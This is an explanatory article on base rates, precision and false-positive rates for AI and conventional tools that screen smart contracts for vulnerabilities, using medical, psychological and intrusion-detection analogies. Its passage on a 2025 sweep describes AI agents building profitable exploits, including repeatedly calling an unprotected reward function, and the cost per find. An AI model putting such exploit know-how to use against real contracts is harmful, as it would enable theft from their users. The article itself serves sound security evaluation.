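# Base rates, precision and false alarms when AI systems screen code for rare vulnerabilities

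## How rarity turns a good test into mostly false alarms

Vulnerability screening sorts programs into those that probably contain a security flaw and those that probably do not. Conventional tools have long done this by matching code against known patterns of error, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a growing share of it. Suppose a vendor reports that such a tool has 80% recall, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 vulnerable programs, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning it also flags 5 of every 100 safe ones. The share of its alarms that are real depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of screened programs that are vulnerable. If half the programs are vulnerable, 94% of the alarms are real, but if one in a thousand is, the figure drops below 2%.

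A good deal of this screening is done on smart contracts, which are programs that sit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and run whenever someone sends them a transaction. Many of them hold money, which they lend, exchange or release under set conditions. Anyone can examine the deployed code, its owners often cannot change it, and a thief's transfer is hard to reverse. In one well-known flaw, reentrancy, a contract sends a withdrawal before it lowers the customer's recorded balance, so an attacker's contract can request the same money again before the balance changes. Developers commission an audit to catch such mistakes before launch. The auditors compare the code with what it should do, run automated tools and report their findings by severity. The developers fix the problems they accept, and the auditors usually check the fixes.

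A reviewer can use an AI system in several ways. The simplest is to give a model one contract or function and ask for a yes or no answer on whether it is vulnerable, perhaps to one named type of flaw. The reviewer can also ask for a list of findings, which is more like an audit report but harder to score, because nobody can count all the possible flaws that the model correctly left out. The model can also run as an agent that writes an attack, tries it on a private copy of the blockchain, reads the result and tries again. Each of these uses can produce both real and false alarms.

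### Four counts and the measures built on them

Suppose the vendor's tool screens 10,000 contracts, 100 of which are vulnerable. Each contract is a unit, the thing that receives one verdict. A unit could also be a single function or a commit (one recorded change to a program). Every unit falls into one of four cells in a grid called a confusion table.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
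| Flagged | 80 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π (prevalence in medicine) | share of units that are vulnerable | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Sensitivity, s (the same as recall) | share of vulnerable units that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 | 80% |
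| False-positive rate, f | share of safe units that the tool flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 495 / 9,900 | 5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value in medicine) | share of flagged units that are vulnerable | TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 575 | 13.9% |
| False discovery rate | share of flagged units that are safe | FP / (TP + FP) = 495 / 575 | 86.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | sensitivity divided by false-positive rate | 0.80 / 0.05 | 16 |
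| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 675 | 0.24 |

Most misreadings of a tool's score come from using the wrong denominator. Sensitivity divides the 80 vulnerable contracts that the tool caught by all 100 vulnerable contracts, while precision divides them by the 575 flagged contracts. The false-positive rate divides the 495 false alarms by the number of safe contracts, while the false discovery rate divides them by the 575 flagged ones. A reader who takes "5% false positives" to mean that 5% of the alarms are false is therefore too low by a factor of 17, because 86% of them are.

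F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two, so the 80% recall cannot make up for the 13.9% precision. F1 does not include true negatives. Like precision, it changes with the base rate, and the same tool would score 0.86 on a test set where half the samples were vulnerable.

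Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the least helpful figure for rare flaws. The tool gets 9,485 of the 10,000 contracts right, or 94.85%, but a rule that never flags anything gets 99% right.

### From the counts to a formula

Nothing in the table depends on there being exactly 10,000 contracts. Among N units, πN are vulnerable and the tool flags a share s of them, which gives πsN true positives. The other (1 − π)N units are safe and the tool flags a share f of those, which gives (1 − π)fN false positives. Precision is the true positives divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

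precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given a flaw into the probability of a flaw given an alarm. With π = 0.01, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, it gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), the same 13.9%.

A second form is easier to use in one's head. Dividing true positives by false positives, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flagged unit is vulnerable:

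odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × s / f

The first factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone ran the tool. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is 16 given the vendor's two rates. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 16 gives odds of 16 to 99, so 16 of every 115 alarms are real. Improving the tool doesn't change the prior odds, because they depend only on the code.

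The same separation applies outside software. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* treats laboratory research as a diagnostic test for hypotheses. The base rate of true hypotheses is very low in Alzheimer's disease, where good leads are few, and probably higher in haemophilia, whose causes researchers understand better.

Holding the vendor's tool fixed and varying only the base rate gives the following figures for 10,000 units.

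| Base rate | Prior odds | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4,000 | 250 | 94.1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 800 | 450 | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 62 |

As vulnerable contracts become rarer, the number of real alarms falls and the number of false ones rises toward 500, which is 5% of all contracts screened. A batch with no vulnerable contracts would still produce 500 alarms, so the number of alarms is a poor guide to how many contracts are vulnerable. Between the last two rows, the number of vulnerable contracts falls from 100 to 10, but the total number of alarms falls only from 575 to about 508.

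Better recall raises precision only slightly. If the tool caught every vulnerable contract at a base rate of 1%, there would be 100 real alarms and the same 495 false ones, and precision would rise from 13.9% to 16.8%. Halving the false-positive rate while keeping recall at 80% would raise it to 24.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-positive rate) must equal the odds against a contract being vulnerable, which are 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1% and 999 to 1 at 0.1%. With recall at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8% at the first base rate and 0.08% at the second.

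Fixing the flaws that one tool finds also lowers the precision of the next screen. Suppose the developers fix the 80 flaws the tool found, then run a second tool that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. Only 20 vulnerable contracts remain. The second tool would flag 16 of them along with 499 safe ones, a precision of about 3%.

A verdict of "safe", by contrast, is almost always right. Of the 9,425 contracts that the tool passes, only 20 are vulnerable, so a pass is correct about 99.8% of the time. But 99% of all the contracts were safe to begin with, and the tool still misses a fifth of the vulnerable ones.

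### How other fields met the problem

An unsigned medical article from 1914, *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests*, worked out this effect in counts. Its first example is a test that is positive in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. Among 900 sick and 100 healthy patients, only 1 positive result in 82 is wrong. If a physician gives the same test to every patient in a practice where 10% have the disease, half of the positives are wrong. For rarer diseases, the article assumes a better test, 95% reliable in both directions, and a series of 1,000 feverish patients, of whom 20 have poliomyelitis or meningitis. The test is positive in 19 of the 20 but also in 49 of the others, so about 70% of the positive results are wrong. In the last example, a rabies test that was wrong only once in a thousand times, applied to the whole population, would give about a thousand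 false diagnoses for each correct one.

The article also suggests that practitioners had not noticed the problem because they gave the new tests mostly to patients they already suspected of having the disease. In such a group, almost any test with some connection to the disease looks excellent, and each success strengthens the doctor's faith in it. A tool that screens code has the same advantage when it is evaluated on a test set in which half of the programs are vulnerable.

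Psychologists encountered the problem in diagnostic tests. The standard work, Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), counts a test as efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Meehl and Rosen had also noticed that their clinical colleagues treated the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* examined this habit decades later. Later experimenters found the same neglect of base rates in many settings. Some found that people did use base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant ones affected their answers. Readers can make the same mistake when a report on a screening tool gives recall but omits the base rate.

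At a base rate of 1%, the vendor's tool fails Meehl and Rosen's standard, since its accuracy is 94.85% and calling all the code safe would be right 99% of the time. This is a reason to distrust accuracy as a measure, but hardly a reason to discard the tool, because accuracy gives a missed flaw and a false alarm the same weight. A missed flaw in a contract that holds millions of dollars is far worse than an hour spent on a false alarm.

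Medicine eventually made the distinction part of its basic statistics. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) as generally stable for a given test, and predictive values as varying with prevalence. *The sensitivity and specificity of tests* gives the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken under exertion, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. In one group of patients its precision was 0.86, which is what those rates give when about half of the patients are ill. In a community sample of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, it produced 60 true positives and 100 false positives, a precision of 0.38. *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* (1995) proposed that published assessments standardise their predictive values for prevalence, because most diseases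 are rarer in clinics than in the populations that researchers study.

The precision formula assumes that s and f are the same on new code as on the test set, but both rates can change if the new code differs in kind, and not only in how often it is vulnerable. *MMSE in primary care practice* discusses a medical example, the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test for cognitive impairment that performs fairly well in specialist clinics. Its positive results are less trustworthy in general practice because impairment is less common there, and several studies suggest that the test itself is also less accurate in that setting.

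Factories faced a version of this problem in which the test was usually a human inspector. Manufacturers use quality-control plans to decide how many items to sample from a lot and when to reject the lot, and these plans traditionally assumed that inspectors made no mistakes. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a doctoral dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, distinguished type I errors (calling a good item bad) from type II errors (calling a bad item good). It recalculated a lot's chance of acceptance with both present and examined the cost of using a plan designed for perfect inspectors when the real ones err.

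The dissertation pointed to considerable evidence that most inspection operations are prone to error. Four decades later, Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, was still studying the subject. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) described a project there that reviewed the literature, observed inspection processes and designed an experiment to test them. When defects are rare, even an inspector who seldom rejects a good item can reject more good items than bad ones. Suppose an inspector misses 25% of defective parts and rejects only 2% of good ones, and one part in a thousand is defective. Out of 10,000 parts, the inspector will reject 7 or 8 bad ones and about 200 good ones.

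### From intrusion alarms to AI-found vulnerabilities

In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the argument to intrusion detection, the practice of monitoring a computer system's logs for signs of an attack. It considered a small installation with a few tens of workstations that produce a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70%, precision at that false-positive rate falls only to 58%, but a higher false-positive rate reduces precision much more. At 1 in 1,000, with the records grouped into 100,000 events of ten each, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most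 two real ones.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results for detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so roughly one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would be real. The best detectors came close to the requirement, though Axelsson called it an open question how well their results would carry over to the field. In the largest evaluation, the attacks had changed between training and testing but the harmless background traffic apparently had not, so the test may have barely measured whether the detectors could ignore unfamiliar but harmless activity.

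The conclusion was that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, and that false alarms should be measured against the number of intrusions one expects to find, not the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. For the vendor's tool at a base rate of 1%, that means reporting six false alarms per real finding instead of a 5% false alarm rate.

Two parts of Axelsson's case rest on assumptions. The figure of two intrusions a day was a reasoned guess, and Axelsson called the probabilities subjective. The view that operators stop believing a system's alarms once half are false came from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The arithmetic is valid whatever the true values are, but it does not establish the exact point at which a detector becomes useless.

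To introduce the fallacy, Axelsson used a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, along with 9,999 of the healthy. A positive result therefore means about a 1% chance of illness. Twenty-five years later, Dolan-Gavitt used the same numbers in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), to explain that language models that hunt for vulnerabilities produce so many false reports because vulnerabilities are rare too. Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for offensive security, which means attacking systems to find their weaknesses.

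Dolan-Gavitt said that being able to run commands was not enough for an agent to weed out its own mistakes. In one example, an agent believed it had read a password file from the target when a quoting error had made it read its own. Asking a model whether a finding was real also gave very high false-positive rates, so XBOW had separate, non-AI code check the evidence for each finding. Dolan-Gavitt was judging the models of mid-2025 and allowed that this might change. Better models can raise the likelihood ratio a great deal, but that ratio is still multiplied by the prior odds that the code is vulnerable. The 1 in 10,000 in the talk is the base rate of an imaginary disease, so an auditor has to find the base rate of vulnerabilities in contracts separately.

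## Choose the unit and estimate how many units are vulnerable

The base rate of vulnerabilities in smart contracts depends on whether an auditor counts projects, contracts or functions, and on what qualifies as vulnerable, which can range from a suspicious line of code to a profitable theft. Either choice can change the rate by a factor of a hundred. The base rate must also use the same unit as the tool's error rates, so a base rate per contract can't be combined with a false-positive rate per function.

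### One project, several base rates

A project that enters an audit contest, in which outside auditors compete for a prize by finding flaws, usually has at least one flaw. Researchers collected 516 exploitable bugs from 2021 and 2022, 462 of them from contests on one platform, Code4rena. The bugs came from 167 contracts, an average of about three per contract. The collection leaves out code in which nobody found a bug, so it doesn't show how many projects are clean, but three flaws is a reasonable number for an example.

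Suppose a project has 20 contracts containing 400 functions in total. Three of the functions, in three different contracts, have one flaw each. A tool could give one verdict for the whole project, one for each contract or one for each function. It could also give a separate verdict for each of ten types of flaw.

| Unit | Number of units | Vulnerable units | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 1 | 1 | 100% |
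| Contract | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Contract paired with one flaw type | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Function | 400 | 3 | 0.75% |
| Function paired with one flaw type | 4,000 | 3 | 0.075% |

The error rates change with the unit too. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of safe functions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one function in a safe contract of 20 functions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure would be lower because mistakes cluster in practice, since one harmless coding habit can set off the same alarm several times in a contract. In *Turn the Rudder*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran five reentrancy detectors and got alarms on 31,720 functions in 21,212 contracts, about 1.5 per contract.

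The most useful unit is usually the piece of code a reviewer opens in response to one alarm. Functions work well for a missing permission check but badly for flaws that arise between contracts, where no single function is at fault. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on known flaws and past attacks, reports that agents also detected flaws less often when the flaws involved several contracts or the rules of one particular protocol.

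The choice of unit also determines whether copies of the same code are counted separately. Durieux, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, obtained source code for 972,975 contracts on Ethereum, the blockchain where most of this research takes place. After they removed duplicates, 47,518 were left. A flawed contract deployed at a thousand addresses counts as a thousand vulnerable units if the unit is an address, and as one if the unit is a distinct program. Counting distinct programs suits an estimate of review work, because nobody needs to read the same code twice, but an estimate of how many contracts a thief could empty has to count addresses.

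### What counts as vulnerable

Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. They call a contract vulnerable if an analysis tool has flagged it, rightly or wrongly. It is exploitable if an outside attacker could use the flaw, so a dangerous function that only the contract's owner can call does not count. It is exploited if a transaction on the live Ethereum network has triggered the flaw. A narrower definition counts only flaws that would earn an attacker more than some minimum sum.

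The definition of a vulnerability affects the tool's measured error rates as well as the base rate. If a tool correctly reports a flaw that nobody can profit from, the report is a true positive under a broad definition but a false positive under one that requires profit. An auditor who cares only about theft therefore needs error rates from a test that counted only flaws that allow theft.

The broadest definition counts a contract as vulnerable if any tool flags it, which gives a nearly useless base rate. Durieux and colleagues ran nine analysis tools on their 47,518 contracts, and at least one tool flagged 44,589 of them, just under 94% (their abstract says 97%). Durieux and colleagues took this total as a sign of many false positives. The share flagged by each tool ranged from 0.1% for HoneyBadger to 73% for Oyente, mostly for arithmetic issues in Oyente's case. At least four tools agreed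 on an arithmetic flaw in only 937 contracts and on reentrancy in only 133.

Tools can agree that a contract is vulnerable and still be wrong. HoneyBadger looks for decoys, which are contracts built to look vulnerable so that would-be thieves send them money. It identified 15 reentrancy decoys that three other tools had reported as vulnerable. The tools also missed real flaws. On a separate set of 69 contracts with 115 known flaws, all nine tools together found only 48, or 42%. The 94% of contracts that were flagged therefore include many safe ones, and the remaining 6% may include vulnerable ones.

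The data that Perez and Livshits gathered from six earlier projects vary even more. A tool called Zeus flagged 861 of 1,120 contracts, or 77%, while teEther flagged 1,532 of 784,344, or 0.2%. The rates differ partly because teEther tries to construct a working attack, whereas Zeus checks the code against rules. Oyente and Securify both looked for reentrancy, but only 185 of the 774 contracts flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both.

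Zheng and colleagues had people check the reentrancy alarms that tools raised across 139,424 distinct Ethereum contracts. They trained students in how reentrancy works, and the 48 who scored perfectly on a 15-contract test examined the flagged functions along with two doctoral researchers. The tools had flagged 21,212 contracts, or 15% of the total, and the reviewers confirmed the flaw in 34. The confirmed share was 0.024% of all the contracts, about 600 times smaller than the flagged share.

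That figure covers only one type of flaw, and it is a minimum even for that type, because nobody checked the contracts that the tools did not flag. All 34 confirmed cases involved the same command for sending money. When Zheng and colleagues ran the tools on contracts that had suffered reentrancy attacks in the previous two years, the tools reported nothing.

### From flagged to exploited

Blockchains keep a permanent record of every transaction, so researchers can check whether anyone has exploited a flaw. Perez and Livshits took their data from six projects that had analysed 821,219 contracts and flagged 23,327 as vulnerable. They replayed more than 20 million transactions involving the flagged contracts and searched the executed instructions for traces of six types of attack. For reentrancy, they looked for a contract that called another and was called back before the transaction ended.

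| Flaw type | What goes wrong | Flagged | Apparently exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | an outsider calls back in before the balance changes | 4,337 | 116 | 2.7% |
| Unhandled exception | the contract ignores a failed payment | 11,427 | 264 | 2.3% |
| Locked Ether | money can no longer leave the contract | 7,285 | 0 | 0% |
| Transaction order | the result depends on which transaction runs first | 1,881 | 54 | 2.9% |
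| Integer overflow | a number passes its size limit and wraps round | 2,492 | 62 | 2.5% |
| Unrestricted action | an outsider can do what only the owner should | 5,163 | 42 | 0.8% |
| Any of the six | | 23,327 | 463 | 1.98% |

Some contracts appear in more than one row, so the rows add up to more than the total.

Using 1.98% as a base rate would be a mistake because its denominator is flagged contracts, which makes it closer to the precision of the six projects' tools under a very strict definition. The exploited share of all 821,219 contracts is 0.056%.

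The 463 cases include some that were not attacks. The search could not distinguish a malicious callback from a harmless one, and one of the transaction-order cases was users checking their own balances. The largest reentrancy loss, about 5,880 of a total of 6,076 Ether (Ethereum's currency), came from developers who attacked their own contract to confirm the flaw was real. The count also misses some attacks, because the search covered only contracts that a tool had flagged, and the data set did not include the two most famous victims, TheDAO and the Parity wallet. The check for locked Ether covered only one cause, a contract's reliance on another that no longer exists, which may be why it found no cases.

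The exploited share can understate the number of real flaws, because most of the contracts were not worth robbing. Perez and Livshits found that only about 2,000 of the 23,327 flagged contracts held any Ether and that ten of them held about 95% of it. They examined the six richest by hand, could analyse five, and judged none of the reported flaws in those five exploitable. Across Ethereum, 3% of 15.5 million contracts had a balance above zero. Timing also matters. A group of 48 identical contracts would have paid out to anyone who sent the right transaction, but each held money for only about a minute at a time, and nobody stole it.

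Another group of researchers examined how many flagged contracts were exploitable. Seven detectors flagged 4,364 of 136,969 distinct contracts, and the researchers judged 75.27% of those flagged to be unexploitable. That leaves about 1,080 exploitable contracts, or 0.8% of the total. Attackers had used the flaws in 66 of them, or about 0.05% of all the contracts, which is close to the share that Perez and Livshits's counts give for different contracts and tools. Both figures leave out attacks on contracts that no tool had flagged.

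Some flaws are not exploitable, even in code that researchers chose for its flaws. In a standard set of 143 vulnerable contracts, 91 (64%) were exploitable. A tool that flagged exactly these 143 contracts would have a precision of 100% if the auditor counts all flaws, but 64% if the auditor counts only exploitable ones.

### A sweep of 2,849 live contracts

The best evidence on profitable flaws comes from an experiment with AI agents that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in December 2025. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether agents could steal from contracts with no known flaws. They used simulated copies of the blockchain, so no real money moved. They started with every contract deployed between April 1 and October 1, 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, an Ethereum-compatible blockchain, and narrowed the set in steps.

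| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed in the six months | 9,437,874 |
| Follows ERC-20, the standard format for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has published source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available on exchanges | 2,849 |

Two agents, one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5, made one attempt at each contract. An agent had up to an hour, simulated currency and tools for testing an attack. An attack counted as a success only if the agent gained at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Both agents found two flaws that were new to the researchers, worth $3,694 together.

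One flaw was in a token that paid its holders a share of every transaction. The developers had added a public function for calculating rewards but forgotten to make it read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. The same attack would have earned nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against. The other flaw was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator had not named anyone to receive the trading fees, any caller could name an address and collect them. A real attacker found this flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000.

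Running the GPT-5 agent on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 a run. The agent found two vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $1,738 each. The average revenue was $1,847 per find, which left a profit of $109. The cost per find is the cost per run divided by the share of runs that succeed, so a low base rate can make each find expensive even when each run is cheap. Xiao and colleagues expected the cost per find to fall as agents improve and as attackers learn to skip contracts unlikely to have a flaw.

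Two finds in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07%, but an estimate based on only two finds is imprecise. We can calculate its uncertainty with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events. A sweep would produce two or more finds only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 0.24, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 7.22. Dividing these expected numbers by 2,849 gives a 95% interval of about 0.009% to 0.25%.

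This is the rate of finds, and the agents may have missed some contracts that they could in principle have robbed. A false alarm was nearly impossible, because each success had to produce money in the simulation, so the base rate is roughly the rate of finds divided by sensitivity. Nobody knows the agents' sensitivity to undiscovered flaws, but tests on past attacks suggest a range:

- Ten models together, with eight attempts each, exploited 207 of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, or 51%. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the sweep, exploited 13 of the 20 that attackers robbed after its training data ended, or 65%.
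- The best agent in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* detected 65% of the flaws behind real incidents and 47.5% of those in a curated set.
- Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, also used real incidents, and their best results were 37.5% for detecting flaws and 43.7% for exploiting them.

If sensitivity is between 40% and 65%, the two finds imply that the sweep contained three to five exploitable contracts, or 0.11% to 0.18% of the total. Dividing the ends of the Poisson interval by the same sensitivities widens the range to between 0.013% and 0.63%.

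There are several reasons to think the result is still a lower bound. The benchmark scores come from flaws that human attackers had already found and used, which are probably easier than the average undiscovered flaw. The score also combines ten models with eight attempts each, so it overstates the sensitivity of an agent that had one attempt. If the real sensitivity was 10%, the base rate would be 0.7%. Xiao and colleagues also left out contracts with flaws they already knew about. Finally, the definition excludes flaws that freeze customers' money without enriching anyone, attacks worth less than the threshold and attacks that would have been profitable only in June.

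The floor applies to tokens with published code and money behind them. Most of the 9.4 million contracts at the start of the filtering were not such tokens, and the share of them that a thief could profitably rob may be well below 0.07%.

### Correcting a flagged share for the tool's errors

Most auditors cannot run a sweep in which every success proves itself. They have a tool that flags some share of the code and makes mistakes in both directions. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave a correction. The derivation starts from the flagged share, which is the denominator of the precision formula:

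flagged share = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The numerator removes the alarms that the tool would raise on code with no flaws, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to account for the flaws the tool misses. When f is zero, the formula reduces to dividing by sensitivity, as in the previous example.

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity flags 5% of an auditor's contracts. The estimated base rate then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

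| False-positive rate, f | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 1.3% |
| 4.39% | 0.8% |
| 4.9% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 0% |
| 6% | −1.4% |

As f rises from 4.39% to 5%, the estimate falls from eight vulnerable contracts in a thousand to none. To tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence, the tool's developers would need to have tested it on about 5,000 contracts they knew to be safe, and confirming that a contract is safe takes a thorough audit. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. At f = 3%, lowering s from 80% to 50% raises the estimate from 2.6% to 4.3%.

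A base rate cannot be negative, but a negative result can show that an assumed error rate is wrong. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this correction, warns that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the sensitivity and specificity that the user assumed. In the last row of the table, the tool flagged only 5% of a large batch. It could hardly have flagged so few if it wrongly flagged 6% of safe contracts, so its false-positive rate on this code must be lower than its developers reported.

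The correction also fails when s equals f, because the tool then flags vulnerable and safe code equally often and its alarms carry no information. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains this case and works through a medical example with wide uncertainty. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test in an East African survey, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%. Applying the correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

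Reentrancy screening is an even harder case. The tools flagged 15.21% of the contracts that Zheng and colleagues studied and, if the 34 confirmed cases were the only real ones, 15.19% of the safe contracts. To estimate the base rate from the flagged share, an auditor would have to know f, the share of safe contracts flagged, to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. For flaws this rare, it is better to check a sample of the code directly.

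Edwards and colleagues add that the error rates must hold in the group under study as well as in the group where they were measured. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong in a refrigerator compressor factory. Detectors there monitored each compressor's vibrations, and a trained reviewer checked a sample of the results. To check the reviewer, Feng and colleagues mixed recordings of compressors with planted faults among recordings of good ones, all of them difficult cases. Excluding recordings the reviewer called undecidable, the reviewer identified 19 of 21 faulty units but also judged 11 of 19 good ones faulty, a false-positive rate of 58%.

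The sample included 200 compressors for which the detectors had raised no alarm, and the reviewer marked 13.3% of those as faulty. A false-positive rate of 58% cannot apply to this group, because it would give a negative estimate. These compressors were easier to judge than the difficult recordings, so Feng and colleagues used a range of lower rates and estimated that 4% to 10% of them were really faulty. Auditors who check a tool's alarms by hand also make mistakes, probably more often on code that the tool handled poorly.

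### Setting a low, middle and high base rate

An auditor can first write the unit and the definition of "vulnerable" in one sentence, such as "the share of deployed token contracts from which an outsider could steal a worthwhile sum today". The published counts are then a starting point, if each is divided by the total number of contracts screened.

| What counts as vulnerable | Contracts screened | Share |
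|---|---|---|
| At least one of nine tools flags it | 47,518 | 94% |
| At least one of five tools reports reentrancy | 139,424 | 15% |
| Flagged and judged exploitable | 136,969 | 0.8% |
| An AI agent makes a profit from it | 2,849 | 0.07% |
| Flagged and apparently exploited | 821,219 | 0.06% |
| Reentrancy confirmed by hand | 139,424 | 0.02% |

The first two rows measure how often tools raise alarms, so they should not be used as base rates. The other four are lower bounds, some looser than others, because they count only flaws that a tool or agent first found. A test set filled with vulnerable code can't supply a base rate either, because its builders chose how much vulnerable code to include.

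For live tokens with money behind them, the sweep supports low, middle and high estimates of 0.01%, 0.15% and 0.6% vulnerable. Gervais and Zhou, who study AI agents that write exploits, assume a rate near the middle one, 0.1%, when they estimate costs. If the definition includes any exploitable flaw, 0.8% is better as a low estimate than as a middle one.

For code that has not yet been audited, the best evidence is the auditor's own records of past audits. Suppose a firm's last ten audits covered 5,000 functions and confirmed exploitable flaws in 40 of them. The central estimate is 0.8% of functions, or somewhat more if the auditors probably missed some. Flaws cluster in hurried or unusual code, so a Poisson interval on the total would be too narrow, and the range should come from the differences between projects instead. If the cleanest projects had flaws in 0.2% of their functions and the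 worst in 3%, those are sensible low and high estimates.

A firm without such records can review a random sample of its code, including code that its tool has passed, as Feng and colleagues did with compressors. Even a sample with no flaws puts an upper limit on the base rate, equal to about 3 divided by the sample size. If 300 randomly chosen functions are clean, the base rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one flaw in such a sample about 95% of the time. Ruling out a base rate of 0.1% would take a clean sample of about 3,000, so for flaws that rare most firms will have to use published counts.

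All three figures should be lower for code that has already been audited. If an audit caught 60% of the flaws and the developers fixed them, 0.8% would fall to about 0.3%. The reduction can be smaller if the next tool looks for types of flaw that the audit did not cover.

The next step should be to calculate precision from all three figures, because using only the middle one would make the result look more certain than it is. The results below are for the vendor's tool on live tokens, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, assuming both rates refer to profitable flaws.

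| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| 0.15% | 2.3% | 42 |
| 0.6% | 8.8% | 10 |

If the auditor can't handle even ten false alarms per real one, a better estimate of the base rate won't change the decision. If the auditor can handle ten but not 42, it is worth reviewing a larger sample before buying the tool.

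## Work out what a reported false-positive rate means and how many alarms it implies

GPTScan combines a language model with conventional program analysis to find flaws in smart contracts. Its developers reported a false-positive rate of 4.39% in *GPTScan* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), while *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reported 97.50% for the same tool. The two papers tested it on different code and also used different denominators. The 4.39% is the share of safe units that GPTScan flagged, which is f in the precision formula. The 97.50% is the share of its alarms that were false, or the false discovery rate. Putting the wrong one into the formula can cause an error of a factor of twenty or more.

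### Recover the denominator from the other figures

Hu and colleagues built an AI auditing agent called Heimdallr and compared it with three existing tools on 30 projects from audit contests. They reported these results for the three tools:

| Tool | Detection rate | "False positive rate" | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | 1.37% | 97.50% | 2.50% | 0.0177 |
| LLMSmartAudit | 31.36% | 99.01% | 0.99% | 0.0192 |
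| Hound | 0.64% | 80.20% | 19.80% | 0.0124 |

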